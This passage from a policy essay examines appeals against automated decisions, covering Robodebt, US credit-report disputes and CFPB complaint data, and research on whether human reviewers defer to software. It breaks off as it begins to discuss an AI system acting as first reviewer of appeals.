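Deadlines help an appeal system work because evidence is easier to find soon after a decision, and an agency can't plan its budget if people can reopen every old case. But Robodebt applied time limits mostly to recipients. A recipient who missed the date in the letter could end up with a debt calculated from averaged income, while the department could demand money for periods five years earlier. In 2016 Parliament also removed the six-year limit on court proceedings to recover benefit debts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended restoring it so that benefit recipients would be in the same position as other debtors.

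A sensible rule would let an agency close a case after the deadline but require it to reopen the case whenever someone produces evidence that could change the result. Suppose 100 of the 300 people in the example who failed to disprove a false debt found their payslips after the deadline. If the agency refused to look at the payslips, it would keep A$200,000 that it was never owed. Reopening those 100 cases and 300 hopeless ones, at A$150 each, would cost it A$60,000.

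The agency needs a deadline too. Services Australia, which now administers the benefits, has no statutory time limit for internal reviews. It aims to finish at least 70 per cent within 49 days (seven weeks), according to the Administrative Review Council's *Social security inquiry Issues Paper*, but it does not publish the number of reviews, their results or how long they take. At the old tribunal, the median time for a first review of a social security case rose from 9 weeks in 2020–21 to 15 weeks in 2023–24. A person could therefore easily wait 22 weeks for an internal review and a first tribunal review.

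National Legal Aid (2025) wants a statutory limit of 90 days for internal reviews. The Administrative Review Council, which advises the government on the appeal system, is examining the issue. Its report was due by 30 June 2026 (Administrative Review Council, *Social Security Inquiry*), but the council was still working on it a month later (Administrative Review Council, *Meeting of ARC 29 July 2026*, 2026).

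A deadline for the agency achieves little unless missing it has a consequence. For a disputed debt, the agency could be required to withdraw the demand until it decides. Automatically granting a disputed benefit is riskier, because some of the money would go to people who do not qualify, and the agency might never recover it. Letting the claimant go straight to the tribunal avoids that risk.

Free advice affects whether people can meet these requirements. According to the council's paper, social security applicants were the group most often unrepresented at the tribunal. Suppose an adviser costs A$120,000 a year and handles 200 cases, or A$600 per case. Preventing one false debt of A$5,850 would then save nearly as much as ten cases cost. Free legal services can also bring test cases that individual appellants can't afford, as Amato's lawyers did. The Royal Commission asked the government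 to consider this public interest work when funding legal aid.

### Whether money moves before the appeal ends

Interim protection keeps a payment, account or status in place, or stops recovery of a debt, until someone decides the appeal. Without it, a recipient who wins may already have gone months without money for rent.

The Royal Commission recommended that Services Australia not start or continue recovery while someone is disputing a debt, unless the law expressly authorises it. The Australian Government accepted this at least in principle in its *Government response*. A policy alone may not be enough. Under Robodebt, officials were already supposed to pause recovery during a review, but the Senate committee report quoted in *Robodebt* (2022) describes an automated process that continued against a client with a brain injury. A request for review should therefore block deductions, action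 by debt collectors and tax refund seizures without an official having to enter the block.

Agencies have good reasons to recover overpayments quickly. The money is public, and some debtors move abroad, go bankrupt or spend what they have. Quick action also protects recipients, because an overpayment that continues unnoticed for a year leaves them with a much larger debt than one caught early. If an appeal always stops recovery, some people will appeal only to gain time. Under the old manual system, staff examined only a small fraction of the discrepancies the software found, so many real overpayments probably went uncollected.

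These are good reasons to detect errors early and write to people promptly, but weaker reasons to collect during an appeal. Pausing collection of the A$5,850 debt in the worked example for 22 weeks, at 4 per cent interest, costs the agency about A$99. The agency also risks never recovering the debt, but it can ask a court for an exception when someone is hiding assets. Urgent collection was hard to justify under Robodebt, because an agency that had waited five years to ask about a discrepancy could presumably have waited five more months for an answer.

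Continuing a benefit costs much more than pausing a debt. Suppose 1,000 people appeal against losing A$700 a fortnight, the appeals take 22 weeks, and 300 people win. If the agency keeps paying everyone, A$5.39 million goes to the 700 who lose. If it stops paying, it withholds A$2.31 million from the 300 who were entitled to it. The agency can later recover part of the A$5.39 million, whereas back pay will not reverse an eviction. Deciding the appeals in 11 weeks would halve both sums, which gives an agency worried about the cost of interim protection a strong reason to hire more reviewers.

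In American law, the right to a hearing before benefits stop depends partly on financial need. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it stops welfare payments. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before holding a hearing, partly because those benefits did not depend on poverty. This distinction is a reasonable starting point, but a disabled person with no other income is in much the same position as someone on welfare. A better rule would continue any payment that someone lives on during an appeal, unless there is strong evidence of fraud, and would limit how fast the agency can reclaim the money if the appeal fails.

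Recovery should pause automatically when someone contests the decision, because people who don't know they can request a pause won't ask for one. A department can also pause recovery for a whole group. After a 2024 tribunal ruling on a different way of allocating income to fortnights, the Australian authorities suspended recovery of the affected overpayments, including those of people who had not appealed.

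### When software blocks someone without a formal decision

All of these protections depend on having a decision to appeal. An online form that blocks an applicant from continuing may leave them with only a message on a screen, and the agency can then argue that it never decided anything. Carney lists avoiding a reviewable "decision" among the ways the Australian government escaped scrutiny over Robodebt.

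*Case 1* (Zußner, Wang and others, 2026) considers how eleven jurisdictions would handle an online platform blocking an application. In the invented case, a restaurant owner applies online for a €5,000 Covid bonus. The platform stops her application and tells her she is not eligible, without giving a reason. When she asks the responsible office, it replies that the block amounts to a formal denial.

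| Country | Status of the block | What she can do | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | An official notification | Appeal to an administrative court | The court finds the facts and decides on the bonus itself |
| Germany | An administrative act, since the office plans no other decision | Object to the authority where required, then sue | The court grants the bonus if she is eligible |
| Netherlands | A decision | Object to the authority, then appeal | The court examines the reasons, data and assumptions |
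| France | A decision based on an algorithm | Appeal | The refusal is void because it did not disclose the algorithm |
| United Kingdom | Open to judicial review | Apply to a court | The refusal is probably unlawful as unreasonable |
| United States | Final agency action | Sue, if she can show a legally recognised injury | Uncertain |

The scholars generally agree that using an algorithm does not protect a refusal from review. In the invented case, the office admits that the block is a denial, so a real Dutch dispute is a better test. In 2020 a man applied for Covid support through a digital form, which stopped him with a message that his housing costs were too low. The authority argued that he could not object because his screenshot was not a decision. The Amsterdam District Court disagreed in 2022. It held that the message had legal consequences because it refused him support and gave the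 reason, and that a decision did not need to look like a formal letter.

The United States is the least certain of the six. A federal court dismissed a claim by a man who said a computer error at the tax authority had cost him his Covid stimulus payment. The court held that the missing payment was not enough of an injury to let him sue, and did not decide whether the authority had made a mistake.

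The restaurant owner was refused informally and asked the office to explain the block. Under German law, a request for an explanation is not an objection, so her time to object could run out while she waited for an answer. She normally has one month to object, or a year if the authority never told her how. An agency could prevent this by treating any message that disputes a refusal, or asks the reason for it, as the start of an appeal.

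Estonia tries to prevent the problem earlier by requiring its public online services to let people resume or restart an application that breaks off. A provider that fails to do so can be liable. This would help someone who mistyped a figure, but someone whom the software wrongly refuses after reading her details correctly needs an appeal. An operator should therefore treat every block that ends an application as a refusal. It should save what the applicant entered and send her a dated notice with the reason and the way to contest it. It should also count these blocks with its other refusals, or any audit of wrong decisions will miss the people who gave up at the screen.

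## Investigating disputed data: US credit reporting

When a person contests a decision, someone has to check whether the complaint is correct. In US credit reporting, this happens tens of millions of times a year. Three credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, keep files on about 200 million people. They collect payment records from lenders and debt collectors, known as furnishers, and sell reports to lenders, landlords and employers. Someone whose file includes a stranger's debt can therefore be denied both a mortgage and a job, although neither the lender nor the employer made the mistake.

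### From the consumer to the lender and back

Disputing an error under the Fair Credit Reporting Act generally means contacting both the bureau and the furnisher, according to the CFPB's *How do I dispute an error on my credit report?*. The CFPB is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that oversees the credit bureaus. A dispute sent to a credit bureau usually passes through e-OSCAR, an electronic system that bureaus and furnishers share:

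1. The consumer sends the bureau her dispute and any proof she has.
2. A bureau employee reads her letter and picks one of 29 codes for the type of error, sometimes adding a line or two of explanation, according to the law firm Cento Law's *e-OSCAR*.
3. The bureau fills in an electronic form with the code and the personal and account details it holds. Cento Law's *What is an ACDV?* notes that the bureau can also attach images of documents.
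4. The system sends the form to the furnisher, which checks it against its own records and returns it with any changes.
5. The bureau corrects, deletes or keeps the entry and tells the consumer the result, generally within 30 days. If the furnisher has changed or deleted the account, the system also copies the correction to the other bureaus it reports to, as the e-OSCAR website explains.

The fourth step is the weakest. Suppose a lender has recorded a loan under the wrong customer's name. When the bureau asks whether the loan is hers, the lender checks the same wrong record and says yes, without anyone looking at the signed contract. In other cases, the lender's record is right but the bureau has put the loan in the wrong person's file. The lender could discover this by comparing Social Security numbers, but only if it checks every digit.

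The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which campaigns for low-income consumers, argues that the bureaus do little investigating. Its *What States Can Do to Stop Credit Reporting Abuses* (2026) describes them as consistently accepting the furnisher's answer, even when the consumer has a court judgment or a police report in her favour. It is hard for outsiders to check how consistently this happens, but the CFPB made a similar allegation when it sued Experian in January 2025 for conducting "sham investigations". According to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Experian Information Solutions, Inc* (2025), one of the CFPB's claims is that Experian relied unreasonably on furnishers' e-OSCAR replies.

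Another allegation is that Experian sent furnishers incomplete records of disputes. Bloomberg Law's *Experian Must Face Biden-Era Suit Over Consumer Data Disputes* (2025) reports that the judge allowed this claim to proceed. Experian denies the allegations and says it investigates every dispute thoroughly. The two sides were still exchanging evidence in January 2026, according to the CFPB's *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*, so the court had not yet ruled on whether the allegations were true.

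Missing documents are no longer a technical problem, because the bureaus have upgraded e-OSCAR to carry the papers that consumers mail in. When they did, the CFPB reminded furnishers that they had to review those papers. Furnishers do not always investigate disputes properly. *Fair Credit Reporting Act Regulatory Update* (Kuehn, Nicholls and Sarvadi, 2026) describes a January 2025 settlement in which Honda's American finance company agreed to pay consumers $10.3 million, plus a $2.5 million penalty, after the CFPB found inaccurate reporting and unreasonable handling of disputes.

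### What counts as verifying a debt

The Act requires a bureau to delete an entry if its investigation finds the entry inaccurate or incomplete, or cannot verify it. Under the text of the Act, then, a consumer does not have to prove that she owes nothing, whereas people did under Robodebt. Some federal courts have weakened this rule by excusing a bureau if the dispute is "legal" or if the bureau cannot objectively verify the error.

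This reasoning makes some sense, because a bureau clerk cannot decide whether a car dealer's contract was void, and a bureau that tried would be acting as a court without hearing the dealer. But it fails once a court has settled the matter. NCLC cites a Florida case in which a thief pleaded guilty to identity theft and fraud. The bureau and the lender still refused to remove the debt from the victim's file, and the court did not hold them liable. NCLC wants states to require an investigation even when a bureau calls a dispute legal, and to state clearly that the bureau must show an entry is verifiable.

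ProPublica (2026), an investigative news organisation, reports that the credit score of Rebecca Sheppard, a Colorado accountant, fell by about 85 points because of a $240,000 student loan belonging to her ex-husband. She disputed the debt twice with the bureaus and then complained to the CFPB. All three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt as hers, without addressing the documents she had provided. She tried again by certified mail, enclosing a letter from the loan's account manager confirming that she was not responsible for the loan. TransUnion sent back a postcard saying it believed the dispute had not come from her.

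Sheppard sued the three bureaus in January 2026. TransUnion would not discuss her case, but said it could not change a furnisher's information without sufficient documentation and clear instructions from the consumer, which Sheppard appears to have already sent.

### Twenty-nine seconds an item

Investigations like Sheppard's may go wrong partly because the bureaus employ so few people to do them. In 2021, according to ProPublica, TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes that covered 38 million items. If each worked 1,800 hours a year and people handled every item, the time available was:

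171 × 1,800 × 3,600 seconds ÷ 38,000,000 items ≈ 29 seconds per item

TransUnion's workers almost certainly did not handle every item. If software dealt with 90 per cent of them, nobody at the company looked at those 34 million items, and the workers had nearly five minutes for each of the others. A worker can also check several items from one dispute together. TransUnion says it has since added staff, but would not say how many.

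Spending ten minutes on every disputed item would have required about 3,500 workers. At a hypothetical cost of $40,000 per worker, that is $141 million a year, or $3.70 per item. The bureau doesn't need to investigate every item, because no investigation is necessary when the furnisher agrees that it made a mistake. A person is most useful when the furnisher rejects a dispute that the consumer has supported with evidence. If one item in ten is such a dispute, spending ten minutes on each would require about 350 workers, roughly twice the number TransUnion had.

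### How many reports are wrong

The best measurement of errors in credit reports is still a 2012 study by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), in which 1,001 consumers checked their reports from all three bureaus and disputed any errors that might matter. As a result, 20 per cent of them had at least one report changed, and 13 per cent saw their credit score change. About 5 per cent moved to a better score tier, which could mean a cheaper loan.

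NCLC calls the 20 per cent "verified" errors, which is slightly too strong because a bureau must delete any entry it cannot verify, and some of the deleted entries may have been true. But 26 per cent of participants reported a potentially material error, and some of those whose credit reports were not changed may have been right.

*Disputes on Consumer Credit Reports*, a CFPB study (Sandler 2021), compares this estimate with others. An industry-funded study from 2011 found somewhat fewer errors, but its method probably discouraged disputes. A 2021 survey by the magazine publisher Consumer Reports found errors in account information for 11 per cent of participants, which is probably too low because the sample over-represented groups with fewer errors. Consumer Reports published another study in 2024 under the headline that more than a quarter of people find serious mistakes. NCLC considers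 the newer results similar to the FTC's, but the studies count different things, so comparing them cannot show whether credit reports have become more accurate since 2012.

Sandler's own data come from about five million anonymised files at one bureau, in which disputed accounts carry a marker. Among accounts opened between 2012 and 2019, the share with a marker ranged by account type from 0.5 per cent for store cards to 2.1 per cent for general credit cards. The files are quarterly snapshots and miss disputes that a furnisher resolved between them, so dividing these shares by the FTC's error rate would not give the share of errors that people dispute.

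On average, a disputed account had been in the file for between two and nearly three years before the dispute marker appeared. The 30-day limit on investigations therefore covers only a small part of the time during which an error can do harm. Disputes were also more common in majority-Black areas, where 2.8 per cent of car loans had markers, compared with 0.8 per cent in majority-white areas. Adjusting for age, credit score and local income narrowed the gap but did not close it. Residents of majority-Black areas may have more errors in their files, or they may check their files more often because lenders, who must send an adverse action notice when they refuse credit, refuse them more often.

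### The surge in complaints

Someone who can't resolve a dispute with a bureau can complain to the CFPB. The CFPB forwards the complaint to the company, which has up to 60 days to give a final answer, and publishes data on the result. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) counts 6.6 million complaints in 2025, about twice as many as in 2024 and nineteen times as many as in 2019. Credit and consumer reporting accounted for 88 per cent of the 2025 complaints, and 5.1 million were about the three large bureaus. Far fewer than 5.1 million people may have complained, since one submission can name up to four companies.

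The CFPB attributes much of the growth to credit-repair firms that charge customers to challenge negative entries, social media influencers who encourage followers to complain, and AI tools that write and file complaints. In comments to the agency, NCLC (2026) replied that companies had flagged only about 3 per cent of credit reporting complaints in 2024 as possibly coming from unauthorised third parties. It added that, because tens of millions of reports are wrong, a small rise in the share of people who complain would produce a huge number of complaints.

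Neither side has good figures. In 2025 companies returned 469,800 complaints as suspected fraud and 63,200 as the work of unauthorised third parties, together about 9 per cent of those the CFPB sent them. But one bureau, which the CFPB does not name, made more than 90 per cent of the fraud returns, so the total mostly reflects that company's judgement. The 3 per cent figure is also weak, because it leaves out any firm that successfully posed as its customer. NCLC's argument explains why complaints are numerous, but not why they doubled two years running. Filing probably became much easier, which would bring in more honest complaints as well as spurious ones.

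### Three bureaus in 2025

ProPublica compared how often the bureaus resolved CFPB complaints in the consumer's favour. The CFPB calls this outcome relief, and it usually means that the bureau reports having changed the file. New leadership took over the CFPB in February 2025, ordered a halt to nearly all its work and tried to dismiss most of its staff. That May, the agency withdrew almost all its guidance on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, according to Kuehn and colleagues. Relief rates then changed very differently at the three bureaus.

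| Bureau | Position with the CFPB | Relief on CFPB complaints | Share of complaints where the bureau confirms an earlier dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax | Consent order since January 2025 | Roughly steady | About 37% |
| Experian | Lawsuit since January 2025, still active | From nearly 20% in 2024 to under 1% in 2025 | About 90% or more |
| TransUnion | Planned action in 2024 that the CFPB never brought | Down by about half by October 2025 | About 30% |

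Under its consent order, Equifax paid $15 million and agreed to reform its dispute process, with five years of compliance after the first year. ProPublica's account suggests that Equifax kept helping people because it had binding obligations, while the other two bureaus did less once they had less to fear. Four senators were worried by the figures and demanded answers from all three companies by 14 May 2026, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Duckworth, Kim, Blunt Rochester Press Credit Reporting Companies on Abandoning Consumers* (2026).

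PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge* (2026) reports a 24 June statement in which the CFPB said that the companies had used different definitions of relief, and that abuse of the portal had made its data an unreliable guide to consumers' experiences. The CFPB also said that the number of complaints the three bureaus closed with relief had risen from 1.3 million in 2024 to 2.1 million in 2025.

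Although more complaints ended in relief, the share that did fell from about 52 to 41 per cent, as complaints about the three bureaus rose from 2.5 million to 5.1 million over the same period. The total of 2.1 million also doesn't show how much relief each bureau gave. If each received a third of the complaints, Experian gave relief in fewer than 17,000 cases and the other two accounted for nearly all of the total.

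Spurious filings could explain part of the fall in relief rates. If they double total complaints while the number of deserving complaints stays the same, the relief rate halves. TransUnion's rate fell by about that much, and the company also says it began sending poorly documented third-party complaints to an internal channel. Spurious filings cannot account for Experian's fall from 20 per cent to 1 per cent, because total complaints would have had to rise twentyfold. It is also unclear why mass filers would have left out Equifax, when one submission can go to all three bureaus.

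Differences in definition are a better defence, because they make it unsafe to conclude from Equifax's higher rate that it treated people better than Experian did. They explain a sudden fall at one company only if that company changed its own definition, which may have happened. According to the CFPB's annual report, when companies chose the wrong category, the most common error was to record an explanation when the consumer had received relief. Experian might have kept correcting files but labelled the results differently. It did not answer ProPublica's questions about the decline.

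The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) also contradicts the bureaus' frequent claim that people complain to the agency without disputing the error first. Experian confirmed an earlier dispute at least as often as consumers reported one, so by its own records nearly all of these people had disputed first. Experian may have considered their disputes already settled, which would explain the lack of relief but not show that the first investigation was adequate.

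The link with enforcement is plausible and has some support from earlier years. The bureaus gave relief in 25 per cent of complaints in 2019 and under 2 per cent in 2021 (ABA Banking Journal, 2022). After the CFPB published a critical report in January 2022, relief increased and replies became more specific (ABA Banking Journal, 2023). The 2019 and 2021 figures also show that relief can fall sharply while the regulator is still working normally.

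The timing in 2025 fits reasonably well for Experian, which takes nearly 60 days to reply and so would have answered most of January's complaints after the change of leadership. TransUnion's rate, however, did not fall until the summer. The legal actions also complicate the theory. Mondaq's *Credit Reporting* notes that the CFPB dropped six enforcement actions under the Act and its regulations but kept suing Experian, the bureau with the steepest fall. In addition, Equifax's order did not specifically mention CFPB complaints. A binding order may well have more effect than a lawsuit that a company expects to survive, but three companies are too few to establish this.

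The comparison is good evidence that Experian changed how it handled or recorded complaints, but much weaker evidence of how many wrong entries stayed in people's files. A bureau can raise its relief rate by deleting correctly reported debts, so a high rate doesn't prove that its files are accurate. The CFPB could resolve much of this uncertainty by sampling 1,000 complaints that disputed the same account with all three bureaus, having someone judge each dispute from its documents, and then checking the person's file at each bureau. Mass filings and differences between complainants would then affect all three bureaus alike.

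If federal enforcement stays weak, state attorneys general can still enforce the Act, and people can sue as Sheppard did. But a bill that NCLC (2026) opposed in testimony to Congress, H.R. 5775, could limit these lawsuits. It would cap damages in a class action at $500,000, which is $5 each if 100,000 people were harmed.

### Filtering mass filings

Mass filing is a problem, though nobody knows how large. A bureau must delete what it cannot verify, so a credit-repair firm can profit by disputing accurate debts and hoping that some furnishers fail to answer. AI tools make each additional dispute almost free to file, and each one takes up time that a worker could have spent on a case like Sheppard's.

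In February 2026 the CFPB added three screens warning people to dispute with the credit bureau first and wait 45 days. It has since introduced checks by email and mobile phone, plans to validate addresses, and is considering letting credit bureaus return complaints from people who did not dispute with them first. The credit bureaus' trade association has also asked for limits on the number of complaints from one internet address or phone number. NCLC describes proposed legislation that would require identity documents and a 60-day wait.

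Asking people to dispute first is reasonable, and most say they already do, but this is hard to prove. About 90 per cent of people complaining about errors or failed investigations say they disputed earlier, while TransUnion confirms an earlier dispute for only about 30 per cent. Some people may be mistaken or lying, but Experian confirms a much higher share, which suggests that the bureaus' records are also part of the problem. A filter that relied on TransUnion's records could turn away about 60 of every 100 people even though they say they followed the rule. It would also block people who complain because they could not submit a dispute, of whom there were almost 16,000 in 2025.

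A simple solution is to treat a premature complaint as the dispute and start the 30-day investigation period. The CFPB's annual report indicates that the bureaus already handle many complaints about inaccurate data this way. This approach also keeps the case in a public count, whereas nobody outside the bureaus knows how often the bureaus' internal channels help people.

Limits on filings per phone number or internet address are harder to defend. NCLC notes that 46 per cent of very low-income households have no home broadband and may have to file from a library or a shelter. Several adults may share one phone, and a victim of identity theft may have to dispute dozens of accounts. Suppose that 70,000 of 100,000 filings are mass-produced challenges to accurate debts and 30,000 are genuine, and that a limit stops 80 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second. The bureau avoids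 59,000 investigations. At the invented cost of $3.70 each used earlier, it saves about $218,000, or $73 for every genuine claim it shuts out, while an error in a credit report can cost a family thousands of dollars in interest.

Sorting filings by what they contain would be better. Software can group those that raise the same objection to the same account, so that the bureau investigates once and reopens the case only for new evidence. A filing that includes a court judgment, a police report or a letter from the lender should go straight to a human reviewer, even if a relative or an AI tool wrote the covering letter. Firms that file for many customers could have to register and show signed authority from each, and could lose their registration for repeated false claims. Their customers should still be able to file for themselves, since some may have valid disputes even if the firm has made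 false claims.

Any filter will make mistakes, so someone independent of the bureaus should examine a random sample of the disputes it rejects. If some are genuine, the bureau can reopen similar cases and loosen the rule that rejected them.

Preventing errors would reduce disputes without turning anyone away. NCLC says the bureaus match data to people using seven of the nine digits of a Social Security number. It wants states to require all nine and to ban impossible entries, such as a "deceased" label on someone whose credit cards show regular payments. But with stricter matching, a lender's typing error could keep a real account out of its owner's file. A missing account can do as much damage as a false debt. Kwami Abdul-Bey, an Air Force veteran in Arkansas, told ProPublica that he could not refinance his home or his car after a mortgage he had paid for ten years disappeared from his credit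 history.

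## Putting a human reviewer on the case

Suppose the bank assigns an employee to review the appeal of the woman whose credit file contains a stranger's debts. Whether the employee corrects the mistake depends largely on working conditions, and the bank controls nearly all of them.

### What the reviewer needs

The reviewer needs the authority to reverse the refusal and the evidence to judge it. Someone who can only recommend a reversal adds one more stage at which the appeal can fail. A reviewer who sees only a score of 84 per cent and the word "refuse" has no basis for disagreeing, but might find one in the list of three loans and the applicant's letter. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) calls these conditions causal power and epistemic access, and adds self-control, roughly the ability to act on one's own judgement. A tired reviewer with forty files left to close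 may lack self-control even with good evidence, so reviewers also need enough time for each case.

A reviewer is independent if they did not make the original decision and do not answer to the person who did. Robodebt's first internal review was not independent, because the case went back to the original decision-maker.

Penalties for disagreeing with the software can be subtle. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns against letting overrides hurt a reviewer's career when managers measure throughput. If upholding a refusal takes one click and reversing it takes a page of reasons, a reviewer with a daily target will learn to uphold. Requiring equally detailed written reasons for both outcomes removes that incentive. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) quotes similar advice from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO,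 that reviewers should be confident they will not suffer for overriding the system.

### What the UK regulator means by "meaningful"

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), sets out what counts as meaningful human involvement, without which British law treats a decision as solely automated. The human should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can still affect the outcome
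- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The UK Information Commissioner's Office wants human involvement in every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as involvement either.

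The draft distinguishes this involvement from *human intervention*, the review a person can demand after a solely automated decision. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) says the reviewer should see all the original facts the system used and consider any new evidence. It also tells operators to analyse the results of these reviews, since frequent reversals may point to a fault in the system. An operator can therefore either put a real decision-maker on every case or automate and provide the safeguards that Article 22C requires.

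Neither list of conditions includes independence from the first decision or specifies how much time is enough. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, calls for independent reviewers, manageable caseloads and a log of every override and the reasons for it.

The ICO's guidance on automated decision-making is apparently still a draft. The consultation ran until 29 May, according to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, lists the guidance as forthcoming.

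The ICO has already applied its test to recruitment, after speaking to more than 30 employers, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* (2026). Most of them believed that their software only supported human decisions. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a hiring manager who sees each candidate's answers and a red, amber or green score. The manager reads the green candidates' answers closely but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes those rejections as solely automated even though a person clicked the button, so the rejected candidates, who have more need of a human decision than the successful ones, do not get one.

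This makes operators' own reports hard to rely on. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a government survey in which 84 per cent of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs and 67 per cent reported significant checking, answers the hiring manager could honestly have given too.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for unlawful automated decisions and for giving drivers too little information, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. Software could suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and the regulator held that a human should have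 reviewed such decisions first. Uber said it would appeal.

### Do people defer to the software?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), the legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies. He argued that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the promise of oversight therefore makes faulty systems look acceptable. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before relying on it.

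Green's case rested partly on laboratory work. In a 2019 experiment with Yiling Chen, participants judged defendants from pretrial case files, and some participants also saw an algorithm's risk score. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, reports that the score made their predictions more accurate, but still significantly worse than the algorithm's own. The review also cites a 2019 study in which participants changed their prediction in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. People in these experiments often ignored the algorithm when it was right.

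*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that tested whether professionals would resist a discriminatory system. In the summer of 2023, the researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

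About a third of the professionals chose without help. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told both AI groups which kind they had, but this made no difference to how far they followed the advice. Neither group followed it closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. Most of them would have earned significantly more by following the AI.

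The advice still changed who got chosen. Without AI, the professionals favoured women somewhat. The fair AI removed that preference, while the generic AI reversed it and also led to discrimination against Italian applicants. So people who often overrode the system, and knew it was biased, still passed on some of its bias. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines, an attitude poorly suited to reviewing the employer's mistakes.

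*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer, more encouraging field experiment, run with a selective American university on 19,545 applications. Two similarly accurate models scored each applicant from 1 to 10, and admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random. For the 14,305 applicants whose scores differed, showing the higher score instead of the lower one raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

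The officers read essays and recommendation letters, and the university never used the score as a cut-off, so they had the evidence and authority that the hiring manager either lacked or did not use. But the result is less conclusive than it looks, because the margin of error runs from about −0.2 to +1.1 points. Only about 4 per cent of these applicants got in, so an effect at the top of that range would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The experiment also cannot show whether the officers decided well, because admissions have no agreed right answer.

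Other field studies that Lee and colleagues review had mixed results. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 per cent gap between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation. Staff screening child welfare calls narrowed that gap to 9 per cent. In Kentucky, judges overrode a recommended bail default more harshly for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. In another experiment, people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

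The studies disagree partly because they used different kinds of participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they knew nothing about. Where experts did something close to their real job, three studies found much weaker bias and four found none. This is encouraging for operators that employ experienced reviewers, but most of these experiments concern first decisions rather than appeals. On appeal, the claimant's arguments should help the reviewer spot errors, though the reviewer may be less willing to admit them because the decision was their employer's.

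Rule-based software can be harder to doubt than a score. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a decision-support tool. According to its entry in a public algorithm register, caseworkers have the final say, but the article suggests they may trust the tool too much because they think it simply "implements the law". Colorado's caseworkers could have thought the same of the benefits software that contained more than 900 incorrect rules.

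### What half the budget buys

TransUnion's staffing in 2021 allowed about 29 seconds per disputed item if people handled them all, which is too short for a real review. In an invented example, another operator receives 60,000 appeals a year and allows 40 minutes for each. That takes 40,000 hours, or 25 reviewers working 1,600 hours each. At €60,000 per reviewer, the team costs €1.5 million, or €25 an appeal.

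Suppose 18,000 of the appeals come from people the operator wronged. A reviewer recognises 80 per cent of them when given 40 minutes, 50 per cent when given 20, and 30 per cent when given 10. Suppose the operator then halves the budget.

| Staffing | Minutes per appeal | Appeals decided in the year | Wronged people who win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full budget | 40 | 60,000 | 14,400 |
| Half budget, shorter reviews | 20 | 60,000 | 9,000 |
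| Half budget, same reviews | 40 | 30,000 | 7,200 |
| Half budget, sorted well | 40 for 20,000 appeals, 10 for the rest | 60,000 | 12,900 |
| Half budget, sorted at random | 40 for 20,000 appeals, 10 for the rest | 60,000 | 8,400 |

Shorter reviews save €750,000, but 5,400 wronged people lose their appeals as a result, so the saving is €139 for each of them. Most wrongly refused benefits or loans are worth far more than that. If reviews stay at 40 minutes, 30,000 people are still waiting at the end of the year. That is a full year's work for the smaller team, and the queue grows by another 30,000 each year.

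Sorting recovers most of the loss if the longer reviews go mostly to people who were wronged. The fourth row assumes that 15,000 of the 18,000 wronged people are among the 20,000 appeals that get 40 minutes, perhaps because they sent new evidence. If the sorting is no better than chance, the result is worse than giving every appeal 20 minutes. The recognition rates matter just as much, and an operator can measure its own rates by giving the same files to different reviewers with different time limits.

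### A second AI system as first reviewer

Software could do this sorting and decide some of the appeals. An AI system can read an appeal on the day it arrives, in any major language, and apply the same instructions to every file, whereas human reviewers get tired and differ in how strict they are. A language model can also read a payslip or a tenancy agreement, which a typical scoring model cannot.

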